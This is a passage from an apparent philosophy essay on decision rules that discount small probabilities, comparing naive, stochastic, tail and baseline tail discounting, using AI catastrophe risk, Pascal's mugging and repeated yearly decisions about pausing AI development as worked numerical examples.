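But someone has to choose the width of the bands. Suppose a catastrophe now has a utility of 0, and each year of delay adds 0.01, up to 1 at the end of the century. Suppose also that the 5% risk is spread evenly over that period. If each band is 0.01 wide, it covers one year and has a probability of 0.05%, so the naive discounter ignores all hundred. If each band is 0.02 wide, it covers two years and has a probability of 0.1%, so the discounter counts all fifty, though nothing about catastrophes makes two years a better unit than one.

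Where the bands begin and end also affects which risks the discounter ignores. Suppose there is a 0.16% chance of a catastrophe of between 0.49 and 0.51 units, with the probability spread evenly over that interval. If one band ends and the next begins at 0.50, each gets 0.08% and the discounter ignores both. If the edges move by half a band, a single band contains the full 0.16% and the discounter counts it.

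A discounter might reply that the width should be the smallest difference the agent cares about. That would be less arbitrary, but it still wouldn't determine where the edges go. If an hour's delay is too short to matter and a decade's is not, then enough unimportant differences add up to an important one. Any edge will separate two catastrophes an hour apart, even though that difference is supposed to be too small to matter.

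Another option is to widen each band until its probability reaches the threshold. The discounter would then not have to justify a fixed width. But the discounter would never ignore anything, because every outcome would fall in a band probable enough to count.

### Bundling

This lets someone make a far-fetched possibility count by grouping it with likelier ones until their combined probability passes the threshold. That is the opposite abuse from splitting a serious risk until each part is small enough to ignore.

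Suppose you give the stranger in Pascal's mugging a 1 in 10^16 chance of delivering 10^18 happy days, which is below even Monton's threshold. You also think there is a 0.2% chance that he is a generous eccentric who will return your money with a gift worth one happy day. If these are separate outcomes, a naive discounter with our threshold of 0.1% ignores the chance of 10^18 happy days. If they are grouped into one outcome, "paying leaves you better off", that outcome has a probability of just over 0.2% and an average value of about 50,000 happy days. It therefore adds about 100 days to the value of paying, and the discounter pays the mugger because the money is worth only one day.

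The same can happen with AI. Suppose there is a 5% risk of an ordinary catastrophe worth 0, and a one in a trillion chance that an AI system creates so much suffering that the outcome is worth −10^15. A plan would prevent only the second scenario, but would reduce the value of a safe future from 100 to 1. If that scenario is a separate outcome, the naive discounter ignores it and rejects the plan. If it is counted as part of "AI catastrophe", it lowers the expected value of doing nothing by 10^-12 × 10^15 = 1,000 units, so the discounter accepts the plan.

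Individuation by preference treats two outcomes as different if people prefer one to the other. This would prevent both of these mistakes, because nobody is indifferent between one happy day and 10^18 of them. But it also lets people split the 5% risk of AI catastrophe by date into risks small enough to ignore. Broad categories such as "AI catastrophe" prevent this splitting, but they group far-fetched scenarios with likelier ones, so the far-fetched ones are no longer ignored.

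Someone could keep the broad headings and value each bundle by its most typical member instead of its average. The generous eccentric is far more likely than the magician, so paying would bring only a small chance of one happy day. But this method also ignores possibilities that are not far-fetched. Suppose a heading combines a 3% chance of a disaster that kills a million people with a 2% chance of extinction. The typical member is the smaller disaster, so the discounter overlooks the 2% chance of extinction.

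### Cibinel's dilemma

In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel argues that any procedure for telling harmless improbable outcomes from troublesome ones either produces fanatical verdicts as bad as those of orthodox decision theory or commits the agent to cyclic preferences. An agent with cyclic preferences might prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. ("Nicolausian" refers to Nicolaus Bernoulli.)

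Widening the bands until they pass the threshold is a simple example of the first problem. The discounter can then count every result of the dart throw, but must also count the mugger's promise again.

A dollar version of a construction by Tarsney makes the second problem easier to see. Someone will draw one of 2,000 numbered tickets at random, and you start with $2,001 whichever ticket comes up. The first trade adds a dollar to the prize on every ticket, then takes $2,001 off ticket 1. The second adds another dollar to every ticket and takes $2,001 off ticket 2, and so on for all 2,000 tickets. Each trade offers an extra dollar on every ticket in return for a 0.05% chance of a much larger loss. If you never let such a small chance outweigh an improvement to every ticket, you will accept every trade. By the end, each ticket has gained $2,000 and lost $2,001, so you are certain to receive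 $2,000. You would prefer the $2,001 you started with, so your preferences are circular.

To avoid the cycle, you have to refuse at least one trade, which means letting a 0.05% chance of a loss outweigh the extra dollar. The argument still works with more tickets and larger losses, so lowering the threshold doesn't help. Tarsney points out that the cycle might be extremely long. An agent who ignores only differences in probability below 10^-15 need not have any cycle with fewer than 10^15 steps, and would be hard to exploit. He still considers cyclic preferences a very serious drawback.

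A discounter could object that this example is about small *differences* in probability, not small probabilities. Halfway through the trades, you have a 50% chance of $1,000 and a 50% chance of $3,001. Neither outcome is improbable, so a naive discounter would count both and could refuse the next trade without contradiction. I think this is a reasonable defence of the naive rule's consistency, but it makes the rule much less useful.

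Tarsney argues that most real choices about existential risk slightly change a probability of catastrophe that was already neither negligible nor 100%. A donor who pays for AI safety research makes this kind of choice. People who dislike fanaticism tend to dislike it in these cases too.

Cibinel argues that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't escape the dilemma, because it brings back either fanatical verdicts or cycles. He also applies the argument to tail discounting, which doesn't depend on how finely anyone describes outcomes. So even if discounters knew exactly what counts as one outcome, they would still have the problem of which outcomes to ignore.

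### Kosonen's minimum test

Without a convincing principle, Kosonen relies on her minimum test, which rejects any partition that would have us ignore Ord's estimates of 1 in 6 for total existential risk or 1 in 10 for AI. She uses it to argue that naive discounting does not undermine longtermism by making existential risks negligible. Longtermism in her discussion is the view that the far future is of utmost importance. An opponent could object that this begs the question, because whether discounters may ignore such risks is what is in dispute, and the test rules out every partition that would let them.

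The complaint is weaker than it looks, because discounters already add probabilities together when they choose their thresholds. Buffon's threshold was the chance of a man dying within a day from any cause. If he had divided death by cause and by minute, each possible death could have fallen below that threshold, even for a dying man. Monton's threshold is the chance of fifty tails in a row. Every other exact sequence of fifty tosses is just as improbable, so if he treats fifty tails as negligible, he has to group the other sequences together to avoid treating every possible result as negligible.

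Someone who thinks Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 risk from AI is far too high can still accept the test, because it concerns only what should follow if the risk is 1 in 10. The case for the test is also stronger at higher probabilities. Suppose there is a 99% chance of extinction this century, spread evenly over its days, and a 1% chance of a single safe outcome. Each day's risk is about 0.003%, so a naive discounter who divides extinction by date ignores all of it and treats survival as certain. It is hard to see how this could count as ignoring only *small* probabilities.

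Applying the test requires first choosing a heading under which to add up the risks, and the test doesn't determine which heading is right. The choice makes no difference for AI at 1 in 10, since that risk is far above the threshold whether it is counted alone or as part of the 1 in 6 total. But it does matter for asteroids, because Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000,000 is negligible by Buffon's standard if asteroids have their own heading, but not if they come under "existential catastrophe". The test also doesn't prevent bundling, because a partition that puts every conceivable disaster under one heading passes easily.

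Barrington suggests that believers in absolute duties could choose the heading by considering the total probability that an act will violate a duty, instead of the probability of each state in which it would. Boris and Doris would then face the same 0.4% risk. This works because the duty clearly distinguishes killing civilians from not killing them. "Human extinction or comparably irreversible harm" is much less definite, and a government would have to decide whether it includes a disaster that kills nine tenths of humanity. Barrington's suggestion also replaces discounting with a rule that excludes acts that are too likely to violate a duty and then maximizes expected value over the rest, without treating any small probability as zero.

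## Why thresholds on single outcomes fail and rank-based rules do not

A short proof shows that a rule that weighs each outcome by its own probability alone cannot both ignore small probabilities and give the same verdict however finely someone divides the possibilities. A rule can do both if it takes into account where each outcome stands in the order from worst to best. The search for a correct partition therefore rests on a mistaken assumption, that discounters should use each outcome's own probability and only need to settle what counts as one outcome.

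### The proof

Suppose a rule gives each outcome a nonnegative weight w(p), which depends only on the outcome's probability p and measures how much the outcome counts in the decision. An expected utility maximizer uses w(p) = p. A naive discounter, before any rescaling, uses w(p) = p if p is at least the threshold t and w(p) = 0 if it is smaller.

An individuation-invariant rule has to give an outcome the same total weight after someone splits it into two equally good pieces. If the pieces have probabilities p and q, then

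w(p + q) = w(p) + w(q).

Now suppose the rule ignores some positive probability a, so that w(a) = 0.

1. The rule must also ignore every probability smaller than a. Split a into a smaller probability b and the remainder, a − b. Their weights add up to w(a), which is zero, and neither weight can be negative, so both are zero.
2. Take any larger probability P and cut it into equal pieces, using enough of them that no piece is bigger than a. By the first step, every piece has a weight of zero.
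3. The weight of P is the sum of the weights of its pieces, so it is zero too.

A rule that ignores one positive probability must therefore ignore all of them. If a is 0.05% and P is the 5% risk of AI catastrophe, P divides into the hundred pathways from earlier. If P is 100%, it divides into two thousand pieces, and the rule gives no weight to something that is certain to happen.

A discounter might give small probabilities a reduced weight instead of none. This doesn't work either, provided that a larger probability never gets a smaller weight. Ten equal pieces of a certainty must each have a tenth of its weight, so w(1/10) = w(1)/10. By the same reasoning, w(m/n) = (m/n) × w(1) for any fraction m/n. Every other probability lies between fractions as close to it as we like, so all the weights must have the form w(p) = c × p, where c is a constant. Unless c is zero, anyone who uses these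 weights is maximizing expected utility.

For example, a discounter could weigh each outcome by the square of its probability, which shrinks small probabilities much more than large ones without a sharp cut-off. The undivided 5% risk would have a weight of 0.0025. Its hundred pathways would have a combined weight of 0.000025, a hundredth as much. An adviser could therefore still remove most of the risk's weight by dividing it into a long list of pathways.

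### Why rescaling doesn't help

Someone could reply that naive discounting isn't quite this kind of rule, because the rescaling makes an outcome's final weight depend on the other outcomes as well as on its own probability.

Rescaling makes no difference. Let W be an outcome's weight before rescaling and R the combined weight of everything else, so the outcome's share after rescaling is W/(W + R). Splitting the outcome changes W from w(p + q) to w(p) + w(q) and leaves R the same. If R is above zero, any change in W changes the share, so the share stays the same only if w(p) + w(q) = w(p + q), which is the equation we started with.

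In the running example, R is 0.95, the weight of the safe future. The undivided catastrophe has W = 0.05 and gets a share of 5%. The hundred pathways have a combined W of zero, so their share is 0/0.95, or zero. Rescaling assigns the missing 5% only to outcomes that passed the threshold. If R is zero, the undivided outcome gets a share of one, but splitting it finely enough makes the share 0/0, which is undefined.

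### A precedent in prospect theory

Psychologists met a version of this problem while trying to describe how people choose. Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979) replaced probabilities with decision weights and assigned value to gains and losses instead of final wealth. The weights are generally lower than the corresponding probabilities, except that people overweight low probabilities. They suggested that this overweighting may help explain the appeal of both insurance and gambling.

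Overweighting small probabilities is the opposite of discounting them, but it has the same flaw when the weights depend only on each outcome's own probability. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance a weight of 0.03 and a 2% chance a weight of 0.04, and values each dollar at one unit. A lottery has a hundred tickets, and there are two ways to award the prizes:

- The first pays $100 on tickets 1 and 2. This is a 2% chance of $100, so it is worth 0.04 × 100 = 4.
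- The second pays $100 on ticket 1 and $99 on ticket 2. Each prize has a 1% chance, so the total is 0.03 × 100 + 0.03 × 99 = 5.97.

This person prefers the second scheme, even though it pays a dollar less on ticket 2 and the same on every other ticket. Lowering that prize splits a single outcome into two, which together get more weight than the original did.

The economist John Quiggin proposed a remedy in his anticipated utility theory of 1982, and Tversky and Kahneman (1992) used the same idea in cumulative prospect theory, a revision of their earlier model. In these theories, an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas give the formula for a descendant of Quiggin's theory, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed as an account of rational attitudes to risk:

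weight of an outcome = r(chance of doing at least this well) − r(chance of doing better)

Here r is a function that rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, each outcome's weight is its probability, and the rule is expected utility maximization.

Under this formula, splitting an outcome doesn't change its total weight, whatever r is. Let G be the chance of doing better than some outcome, and split that outcome into two pieces with probabilities p and q, ranking the first just above the second. The pieces have weights r(G + p) − r(G) and r(G + p + q) − r(G + p). The r(G + p) terms cancel in the sum, leaving r(G + p + q) − r(G), the weight of the outcome before the split. The impossibility proof doesn't apply to these rules, because an outcome's weight depends on G as well as on its own probability.

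In the ticket example, let r(1%) = 0.03 and r(2%) = 0.04. The first scheme is still worth 4. The second is now worth 0.03 × 100 + (0.04 − 0.03) × 99 = 3.99, so the person prefers the scheme that pays more.

### Choosing the worse option

Naive discounters can also go wrong when no risk has been divided. In Kosonen's simplest case, one prospect pays $1,000,000 in a state whose probability is below the threshold and nothing otherwise, while another pays nothing in any state. A naive discounter is indifferent between them, which violates statewise dominance because the first prospect is never worse and is much better in one state.

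An obvious repair is to use the ignored outcomes to break ties. Under this rule, which Kosonen calls lexical discounting, an agent compares options first by their discounted values, and by ordinary expected utility only if those values are equal. An agent following this rule would take the chance of $1,000,000.

But the repair fails in a slightly more complicated case. Kosonen sets the threshold at 3%, which is implausibly high but keeps the numbers simple, and treats each dollar as one unit of utility:

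| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
| Prospect A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Prospect B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

The prospects differ only in state 2, where B pays $90 more. A offers a 50% chance of $10, a 1% chance of $100 and a 49% chance of nothing. B offers a 49% chance of $10, a 2% chance of $100 and a 49% chance of nothing. The discounter drops the $100 outcome from both, valuing A at (0.50/0.99) × 10, or about 5.05, and B at (0.49/0.98) × 10 = 5. The discounter therefore prefers A, and the tie-breaker doesn't apply because the two values aren't equal.

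B loses because raising the payoff in state 2 from $10 to $100 moves that state from an outcome the discounter counts to one they ignore. A better way of individuating outcomes wouldn't help, because the calculation already treats all the ways of winning $10 as one outcome and all the ways of winning $100 as another, as individuation by preference requires.

The reverse case is more troubling for risk policy. Suppose the threshold is again 0.1%, and there is a 0.02% chance of extinction, worth 0, a 0.1% chance of a lesser disaster, worth 50, and otherwise a safe future, worth 100. The discounter ignores extinction but counts the disaster, and values the situation at about 99.95. Now suppose a new policy would turn half of the disasters into extinctions, making the probability of extinction 0.07% and that of the lesser disaster 0.05%. Both are below the threshold, so the discounter would value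 the new situation at 100 and approve the policy, even though its only effect is to kill everyone in some cases where people would otherwise have survived.

### Counting from the ends

Kosonen considers two more plausible rules that use cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of doing *at least* this well. The first is stochastic discounting. For outcomes better than a neutral level of zero, the agent moves up from zero through the possible levels of utility, weighting each increase by the chance of getting at least that far. The agent stops when the chance of reaching the next level is below the threshold, so a very good but unlikely outcome counts only as much as the highest level the agent is likely enough to reach. The agent treats outcomes below zero in the same way, working downwards, and adds the two totals.

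In the four-state example, both prospects have a 51% chance of paying at least $10. Neither has as much as a 3% chance of paying $100, so the calculation stops at $10 and each is worth 0.51 × 10 = 5.1. The agent breaks the tie by ordinary expected utility, which is 6 for A and 6.9 for B, and correctly chooses B.

However, this rule needs a neutral level, and its verdicts depend heavily on where that level is. Kosonen compares a sure $1 with a bet that has a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and otherwise wins $10, using a threshold of 2%. For someone with no money, the loss is an improbable negative outcome, so the stochastic discounter ignores it and takes the bet, which is worth $9.90. Someone with $2,000 would still have $1,000 after losing. That person is certain to end up with at least $1,000 and has a 99% chance of having $1,010 more than that, so the wealthier person refuses the bet because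 taking it is worth about $2,000, compared with $2,001 for the sure dollar.

The choice of neutral level also matters for AI catastrophe. If extinction is worth 0 and a safe future 100, a 0.05% risk of extinction lowers the expected value of the future to 99.95, and the stochastic discounter counts the full loss. If we move the neutral level so that a safe future is worth 0 and extinction −100, the same risk becomes an improbable negative outcome, which the stochastic discounter ignores.

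Tail discounting, which Beckstead and Thomas formulated, avoids the need for a neutral level. The agent arranges the outcomes from worst to best, removes a probability of t from each end, and takes the average of what is left. To state this exactly, let Q(s) be the utility that the agent reaches after counting off a share s of the probability, starting from the worst outcome. Q(0.5), for instance, is the median. The value of a prospect is the average of these utility quantiles between t and 1 − t:

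value = [1/(1 − 2t)] × ∫ Q(s) ds, with s running from t to 1 − t.

With a threshold of 0.1%, we can picture this as a row of a thousand equally likely slots, ordered from the worst result to the best. A tail discounter throws away the first and last slots and averages the other 998. If an outcome falls only partly inside a tail, the discounter removes only that part. If two prospects have the same average, the discounter breaks the tie by ordinary expected utility.

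Beckstead and Thomas point out that tail discounting is an extreme form of the rank-dependent theory described above. The function r stays at (or infinitesimally close to) zero until the probability reaches t, rises in a straight line until 1 − t, and then stays at or very near one. Splitting an outcome therefore can't change its total weight.

Tail discounters also avoid the mistakes about dominance. If one option is at least as good as another in every state, it is at least as good at every position in the row, so its average can't be lower. In the four-state example, removing 3% from each end leaves both A and B with a 46% chance of nothing and a 48% chance of $10. Both are worth about 5.1 after rescaling, and the tie-breaker favours B. In the extinction example, removing the worst 0.1% leaves a 0.02% chance of the lesser disaster in both situations. The tie-breaker then favours the original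 policy, under which fewer people die. However, stochastic and tail discounting both violate Independence, which causes problems over a series of decisions.

### The 5% risk again

If catastrophe is the worst possible outcome, a 5% risk fills the first fifty of the thousand slots. A tail discounter throws away one of them and keeps forty-nine out of 998, so the catastrophe counts as

(5 − 0.1)/99.8 = 4.91%.

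Suppose the adviser now produces the list of a hundred pathways. Each has a probability of 0.05%, so two fit in each slot. The discounter ignores the two pathways in the first slot and keeps the other ninety-eight, which have a combined probability of 4.9%, or 4.91% after rescaling. Since all the pathways are equally bad, it doesn't matter which two are ignored. Adding forty-seven coin tosses to each description would only fill the same fifty slots with more, less probable entries.

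Dividing the risk by date works almost the same way. If an earlier catastrophe is slightly worse than a later one, the first slot contains the catastrophes of the first two years. The other ninety-eight years still count as a 4.91% risk. Individuation by preference failed because of small differences in value between dates, but tail discounting places the dates next to each other in the ranking, so none of them has to pass the threshold alone. Kosonen makes the general point that describing outcomes more finely does not change their order.

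The tail discounter also ranks the earlier policies sensibly. With catastrophe worth 0, doing nothing is worth about 95.1, the safety programme that halves the risk about 96.6, and the reckless deployment plan about 92. Each value is within one unit of the policy's ordinary expected utility, and dividing catastrophe into pathways doesn't change it. Dividing the safe future into a thousand versions doesn't lead to fatalism either, because those versions fill the other 950 slots and the discounter removes only the best one.

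The rule also works when every outcome is improbable. In Pruss's game, where the prize is a random whole number of dollars up to a very large N, a tail discounter drops the highest and lowest results and values the game at about N/2 dollars. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a lifespan chosen at random between zero and one year, where each exact length has probability zero. A tail discounter values this prospect at half a year.

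A rank-based rule requires every entry in the row to have a single utility. Lumping very different outcomes together and assigning them their average value can still distort the result. The earlier bundle of the mugger's magic and the eccentric's small gift had a probability of about 0.2% and an average value of 50,000 happy days. Removing the top 0.1% discards half of the bundle, but the other half is still valued at 50,000 days, which is enough to make paying look worthwhile. If we list the two outcomes separately, the rule discards all of the magic and leaves only the gift. Describing the outcomes in more detail therefore fixes the problem, though a naive discounter could never safely recommend doing so.

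### When the total risk is small

Tail discounting stops anyone from hiding a large risk by describing it in pieces, but it doesn't guarantee that agents will take a small total risk seriously. If the total risk of catastrophe is 0.05% and nothing worse could happen, the whole risk fits inside the first slot, and the tail discounter considers it only to break ties.

If there are worse possibilities, though, they fill the tail first, which can move some or all of the catastrophe's probability outside it. Suppose the catastrophe is extinction, with a 0.05% chance, and there is also a 0.07% chance of a future so full of suffering that extinction would be preferable. The two risks total 0.12%, so 0.02 percentage points of the extinction risk fall outside the 0.1% tail and count. If the chance of the worse future is 0.1% or more, the whole extinction risk counts.

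Kosonen thinks something like this is our real situation. The suffering of humans and other animals may already make the world's total value negative, and may keep it negative. But the world may also be good on balance, or technology may make it so. She finds it plausible that futures better and worse than near-term extinction both have probabilities above any reasonable threshold. Extinction would then be what she calls a normal outcome, somewhere in the middle of the range, and a tail discounter would not ignore even a tiny chance of it.

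This may be the right conclusion about extinction, but the reason for it is odd. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of the future full of suffering and a 0.05% chance of extinction, and a treaty would turn every such future into a safe one. Once the treaty was in force, extinction would take its place at the bottom of the ranking, and a tail discounter would lose nearly all reason to reduce the risk of extinction, even though it would be just as likely and just as bad as before. Beckstead and Thomas make a broader version of this complaint about every transitive theory on which we shouldn't chase tiny chances of enormous payoffs. In such theories, the ranking of our options can depend on what might happen in distant galaxies that we cannot affect.

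The rule also treats risks strangely near the threshold. When catastrophe is the worst outcome, a tail discounter values reducing its risk from 5% to 4.9% as much as reducing it from 0.2% to 0.1%, but gives no value to the final reduction from 0.1% to zero, except as a tie-breaker. Suppose one policy has a 0.09% chance of causing extinction, while another has a 0.11% chance of a minor setback that reduces the value of the future from 100 to 99. The tail discounter ignores the worst 0.1% of outcomes, which covers all of the extinction risk but not quite all of the setback risk, and so prefers to risk extinction. Beckstead and Thomas consider this pattern untenable for bad outcomes. Their judgment is hard to dispute, although a naive discounter would make the same choice.

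### Counting changes instead of final outcomes

Tail discounters can also end up paying Pascal's mugger. Kosonen explains that this happens when the agent already has a high enough chance of getting something comparable to what the mugger promises, for an unrelated reason such as going to heaven.

Suppose you think there is a 0.2% chance of a heaven worth 10^18 happy days, whatever you do with your money. A rule that ignores the top 0.1% of your prospects discards only half of that chance, and the other half counts. You also think there is a 1 in 10^16 chance that the mugger will deliver 10^18 happy days in return for money worth one day. The discarded tail is already full, so the chance you gain by paying adds to the part that counts. It is worth about 10^-16 × 10^18 = 100 days, so you should pay. Without the belief in heaven, you would have refused. The mugger gains nothing by promising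 10^30 days instead, because the extra days would be in the discarded tail.

A discounter who wants to refuse regardless can use the baseline version of the rule. Baseline tail discounting takes three steps:

1. Choose a status quo, usually the result of doing nothing.
2. For each state, work out how much better or worse the option would make things than the status quo.
3. Arrange these *differences* from the greatest loss to the greatest gain, remove a probability of t from each end, and average the rest.

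In the mugging, your chance of heaven is the same whether or not you pay, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Paying makes you one day worse off in almost every state and 10^18 days better off in states with a total probability of about 10^-16. Those states are all in the tail, which the rule ignores, so you keep your money.

This version also answers a complaint that Kosonen anticipates. People drawn to discounting might think that a rule for ignoring tiny probabilities should ignore a tiny probability of extinction. A baseline tail discounter ignores a 0.05% chance of preventing extinction, no matter how many worse futures are possible, because the gain is in the top tail of the differences.

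A long list of small risks affects the baseline rule no more than it affects ordinary tail discounting, because dividing a gain into less likely outcomes of the same size doesn't change its place in the order. If the safety programme never causes a catastrophe itself, it produces a gain of 99 units with a probability of 2.5%, a loss of one unit with a probability of 95%, and no change in the remaining 2.5%. After removing both tails, the baseline discounter values the programme at about 1.4 units and funds it, with or without the adviser's list. The rule would give no weight to a smaller programme that prevented a catastrophe with a probability of only 0.05%, which matters a great deal when many people each have a small chance of making a difference.

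Ignoring the background can also lead baseline tail discounters to pay for a change that doesn't improve their prospects, which ordinary tail discounters would not do. Suppose one of 2,000 numbered tickets will be drawn at random, and you will receive its number in dollars. For 50 cents, you can change the prizes so that each ticket pays a dollar more than its number, except ticket 2,000, which pays only $1. Compared with the status quo, you would be 50 cents better off if any of the first 1,999 tickets were drawn and $1,999.50 worse off if the last one were. The chance of drawing the last ticket is 0.05%, so a baseline tail discounter with a threshold of 0.1% ignores the loss and pays. But the new lottery offers the same chances of the same prizes as the old one, from $1 to $2,000.

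This violates stochastic dominance, the principle that a prospect is better if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of utility and a higher chance of reaching some level. Kosonen argues that the baseline form of stochastic discounting must sometimes violate this principle too, because it also disregards background uncertainty. An ordinary tail discounter would notice that the final prizes are the same and keep the 50 cents.

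## Splitting by year and repeated decisions

Tail discounting, which ignores a fixed share of probability at each end of an option's range of outcomes, worked well when we divided a catastrophe by date, but that case involved only one decision. Suppose a government switches on an AI system that nobody can later switch off, and the system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next century. The year of the catastrophe is then a detail of the outcome, much like the pathway.

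If the government can instead stop AI development, and decides each January whether to let it continue for another year, it faces a hundred decisions, each with its own probabilities. The chance that the coming year's development causes a catastrophe is about 0.05%, so the risk in each decision is small without anyone redescribing the outcomes. A rule whose advice doesn't depend on how outcomes are split within a decision can still give different advice when a policy is divided into many decisions.

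### How yearly risks add up

If the risk of catastrophe is h in each year, given that none has happened so far, the chance of a catastrophe within n years is

1 − (1 − h)^n.

The term (1 − h)^n is the chance of getting through all n years safely. With h at 0.0513%, the total risk of catastrophe is 0.1025% after two years, 0.51% after ten, 2.5% after fifty and 5% after a hundred. The risk therefore exceeds our threshold of 0.1% after only two years.

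Suppose the future is worth 100 if the government pauses AI development every year, and each year of development adds 0.02 to the value of a safe future. A catastrophe is worth 0 whenever it happens. The risk from one year's development lowers expected value by about 0.05, more than the 0.02 gained, so an expected utility maximizer would pause. A tail discounter who considers the year in isolation finds that the whole 0.0513% risk fits in the bottom tail, so they ignore it, compare 100.02 with 100, and continue development. The same reasoning applies in every later year.

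If the government had instead treated the century as one plan, it would have counted a 4.91% risk of catastrophe under the same rule and valued continuous development at about 97, compared with 100 for pausing throughout. So the government carries out every step of a plan that it would reject as a whole.

How often the government reviews its policy can matter as much as how dangerous the policy is. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 risk from AI over a century corresponds to about 0.105% per year if the risk is constant, which is just above our threshold. A government that reviewed its policy every eleven months would face a risk of about 0.097% each time and could ignore it. Kosonen calculates that a yearly risk of 0.18% adds up over a century to roughly Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for all existential catastrophes. Reviewing policy every six months would bring the risk considered at each review below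 the threshold.

The formula assumes that the danger is spread evenly, which may be wrong. Kosonen mentions that there may be a few particularly dangerous moments, such as the development of artificial general intelligence, followed by much safer years. If the whole 5% fell within one decade, the yearly risk would be about 0.51%, which is large enough to count in a yearly review.

The calculation also assumes that surviving one year is no evidence about the risk in the next. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI is dangerous, with a yearly risk of about 1.03%, and a 95% chance that it is harmless. The risk in the first year is again 0.0513%, but the total over the century is only about 3.2%, because each safe year is some evidence that AI is harmless. In the extreme case where all the danger comes in the first year, the total stays at 0.0513%. Multiplying a small risk by the number of times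 we take it can therefore greatly overstate the total.

### Looking ahead

Tail discounters can consider the years together, because they rank their overall prospects. If a government expects to continue development in later years, its prospects already include those years' risks. These later risks can fill the bottom tail, which tail discounters ignore, so that the coming year's risk falls outside it and still counts.

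The table compares continuing this year with pausing for this year only. In both cases, the government expects to continue in every later year. Catastrophe is the worst possible outcome and equally bad at every date. The last column gives the increase in the part of the risk outside the 0.1% tail, before rescaling. Rescaling changes these figures very little.

| Years left, including this one | Total risk if development continues now | Total risk if it pauses this year | Extra risk counted |
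|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.000% | 4.951% | 0.049% |
| 10 | 0.512% | 0.461% | 0.051% |
| 3 | 0.154% | 0.103% | 0.051% |
| 2 | 0.1025% | 0.0513% | 0.0025% |
| 1 | 0.0513% | 0% | 0% |

With at least three years left, the later years alone carry more than 0.1% of risk, so they fill the tail and the government counts nearly all of the extra year's risk. The figure for a hundred years is slightly lower because a catastrophe might have happened in another year anyway. With two years left, only 0.0025% of the total lies outside the tail. With one year left, the government counts none of the risk.

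A government that also foresaw its own later decisions would do better still. It would know that it will continue development in the last two years, because the 0.02 units it gains outweigh the risk it counts then. With three years left, it would pause, because one more year of development would add 0.051% to the counted risk. The same would be true in every earlier January, so it would pause for ninety-eight years and take a total risk of 0.1025% instead of 5%. An expected utility maximizer would also pause in the last two years, but the government's error is about the size that discounters accept when they choose a threshold of 0.1%.

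The baseline version of the rule does much worse. Suppose the status quo is pausing this year and continuing later. Most of the later risk is the same either way and drops out of the comparison, leaving a chance of about 0.05% of losing everything and otherwise a gain of 0.02 units. The baseline tail discounter ignores the loss and continues, whether there are a hundred years left or one. So the trouble seems to come mainly from assessing each year by itself or against a baseline, not from ranking outcomes. Unfortunately, discounters had a reason to adopt the baseline version, since the ordinary one can lead them to pay Pascal's mugger.

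### Judging similar decisions together

In 2016, the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs raised a problem of this kind for discounters in a paper arguing that nobody can rationally neglect small probabilities. Suppose a button pays $1 per press but has a 0.09% chance of killing you each time. A discounter with a threshold of 0.1% who considers each press separately will ignore the risk and keep pressing. Over 5,000 presses, they would earn $5,000 if they survived, but their chance of dying would be 98.9%.

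Smith and Monton replied to Isaacs by proposing to group relevantly similar choices. As Kosonen describes it, if the total probability of some outcome across those choices is above the threshold, the agent should not discount it in any of them. The 0.09% chance of death then counts in full every time, and for almost everyone it outweighs a dollar. Kosonen adds that this approach relies on rational agents being able to commit themselves to future choices.

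The reply fits how many people think about everyday precautions. The lifetime odds of dying in a car crash, as mentioned earlier, are about 1 in 100. If a driver makes 40,000 trips, the risk on each is about 1 in 4 million, far below the thresholds of Buffon, Daniel Bernoulli and Condorcet. A driver who applied any of those thresholds to each trip separately would never wear a seat belt. In 1978, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein compared the single-trip and lifetime perspectives in a study of seat belt use.

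An expected utility maximizer can reach the sensible answer by considering one trip at a time. If a belt halves the risk and a fatal crash would cost the driver forty years, buckling up adds about two and a half minutes of life per trip on average, for a few seconds' effort. Over 40,000 trips, both the benefit and the effort are 40,000 times as large, so the comparison doesn't change. Discounters need to group the trips because their rule can give a different answer for one trip than for all 40,000.

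Repetition can also lead discounters to chase long shots. In a case that Kosonen calls Discounter's Ruin, the threshold is just below 1%, and someone offers you these gambles in turn, each one only if you have won the one before:

- a 1% chance of $10, otherwise losing one cent
- a 1% chance of $10,000, otherwise losing $10
- a 1% chance of $10 million, otherwise losing $10,000

A naive discounter who considers only the current offer accepts all three, since a 1% chance is large enough to count. Together they amount to a one in a million chance of about $10 million and a 99% chance of losing a cent, which is the kind of gamble the discounter meant to ignore. The series can continue indefinitely, with bigger prizes at longer odds.

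### Which decisions belong together

The hundred yearly decisions on AI are about as similar as decisions can be, because each one renews the same policy. Their total risk is 5%, so Smith and Monton's proposal clearly implies that the government should count the full 0.0513% risk each January.

In practice, though, the decisions would differ. A government might license a larger training run one year, let its armed forces use a new model the next, and relax its chip export rules the year after. Each decision might carry a 0.05% risk. If decisions count as similar only when they are the same kind of act, the government assesses each one separately and ignores all three. If they count as similar because they could all lead to an AI catastrophe, the total risk is about 0.15% and none of them is negligible. Deciding how to group decisions therefore raises the same problem as deciding how to divide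 outcomes.

Kosonen asks nearly the same question about different people's choices. To be counted together, do the choices have to be relevantly similar, such as attempts to stop one particular asteroid, or is it enough that they involve similarly small probabilities in very different contexts? The second answer would leave little for a discounter to ignore. Nine independent chances of 1 in 10^16 would together exceed even Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, and most of us probably run more than nine risks of that size in a week.

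Many small chances may not add up to a large one if they aren't statistically independent. Kosonen imagines a googolplex of people (1 followed by 10^100 zeros) who each meet Pascal's mugger. The chance that at least one of them gets the promised happy days is still tiny, because every payout depends on whether the mugger has magical powers. The same is true for one person who meets the same mugger every morning. Someone who ignores small probabilities therefore needn't pay him, even if they consider all their choices together and he keeps returning.

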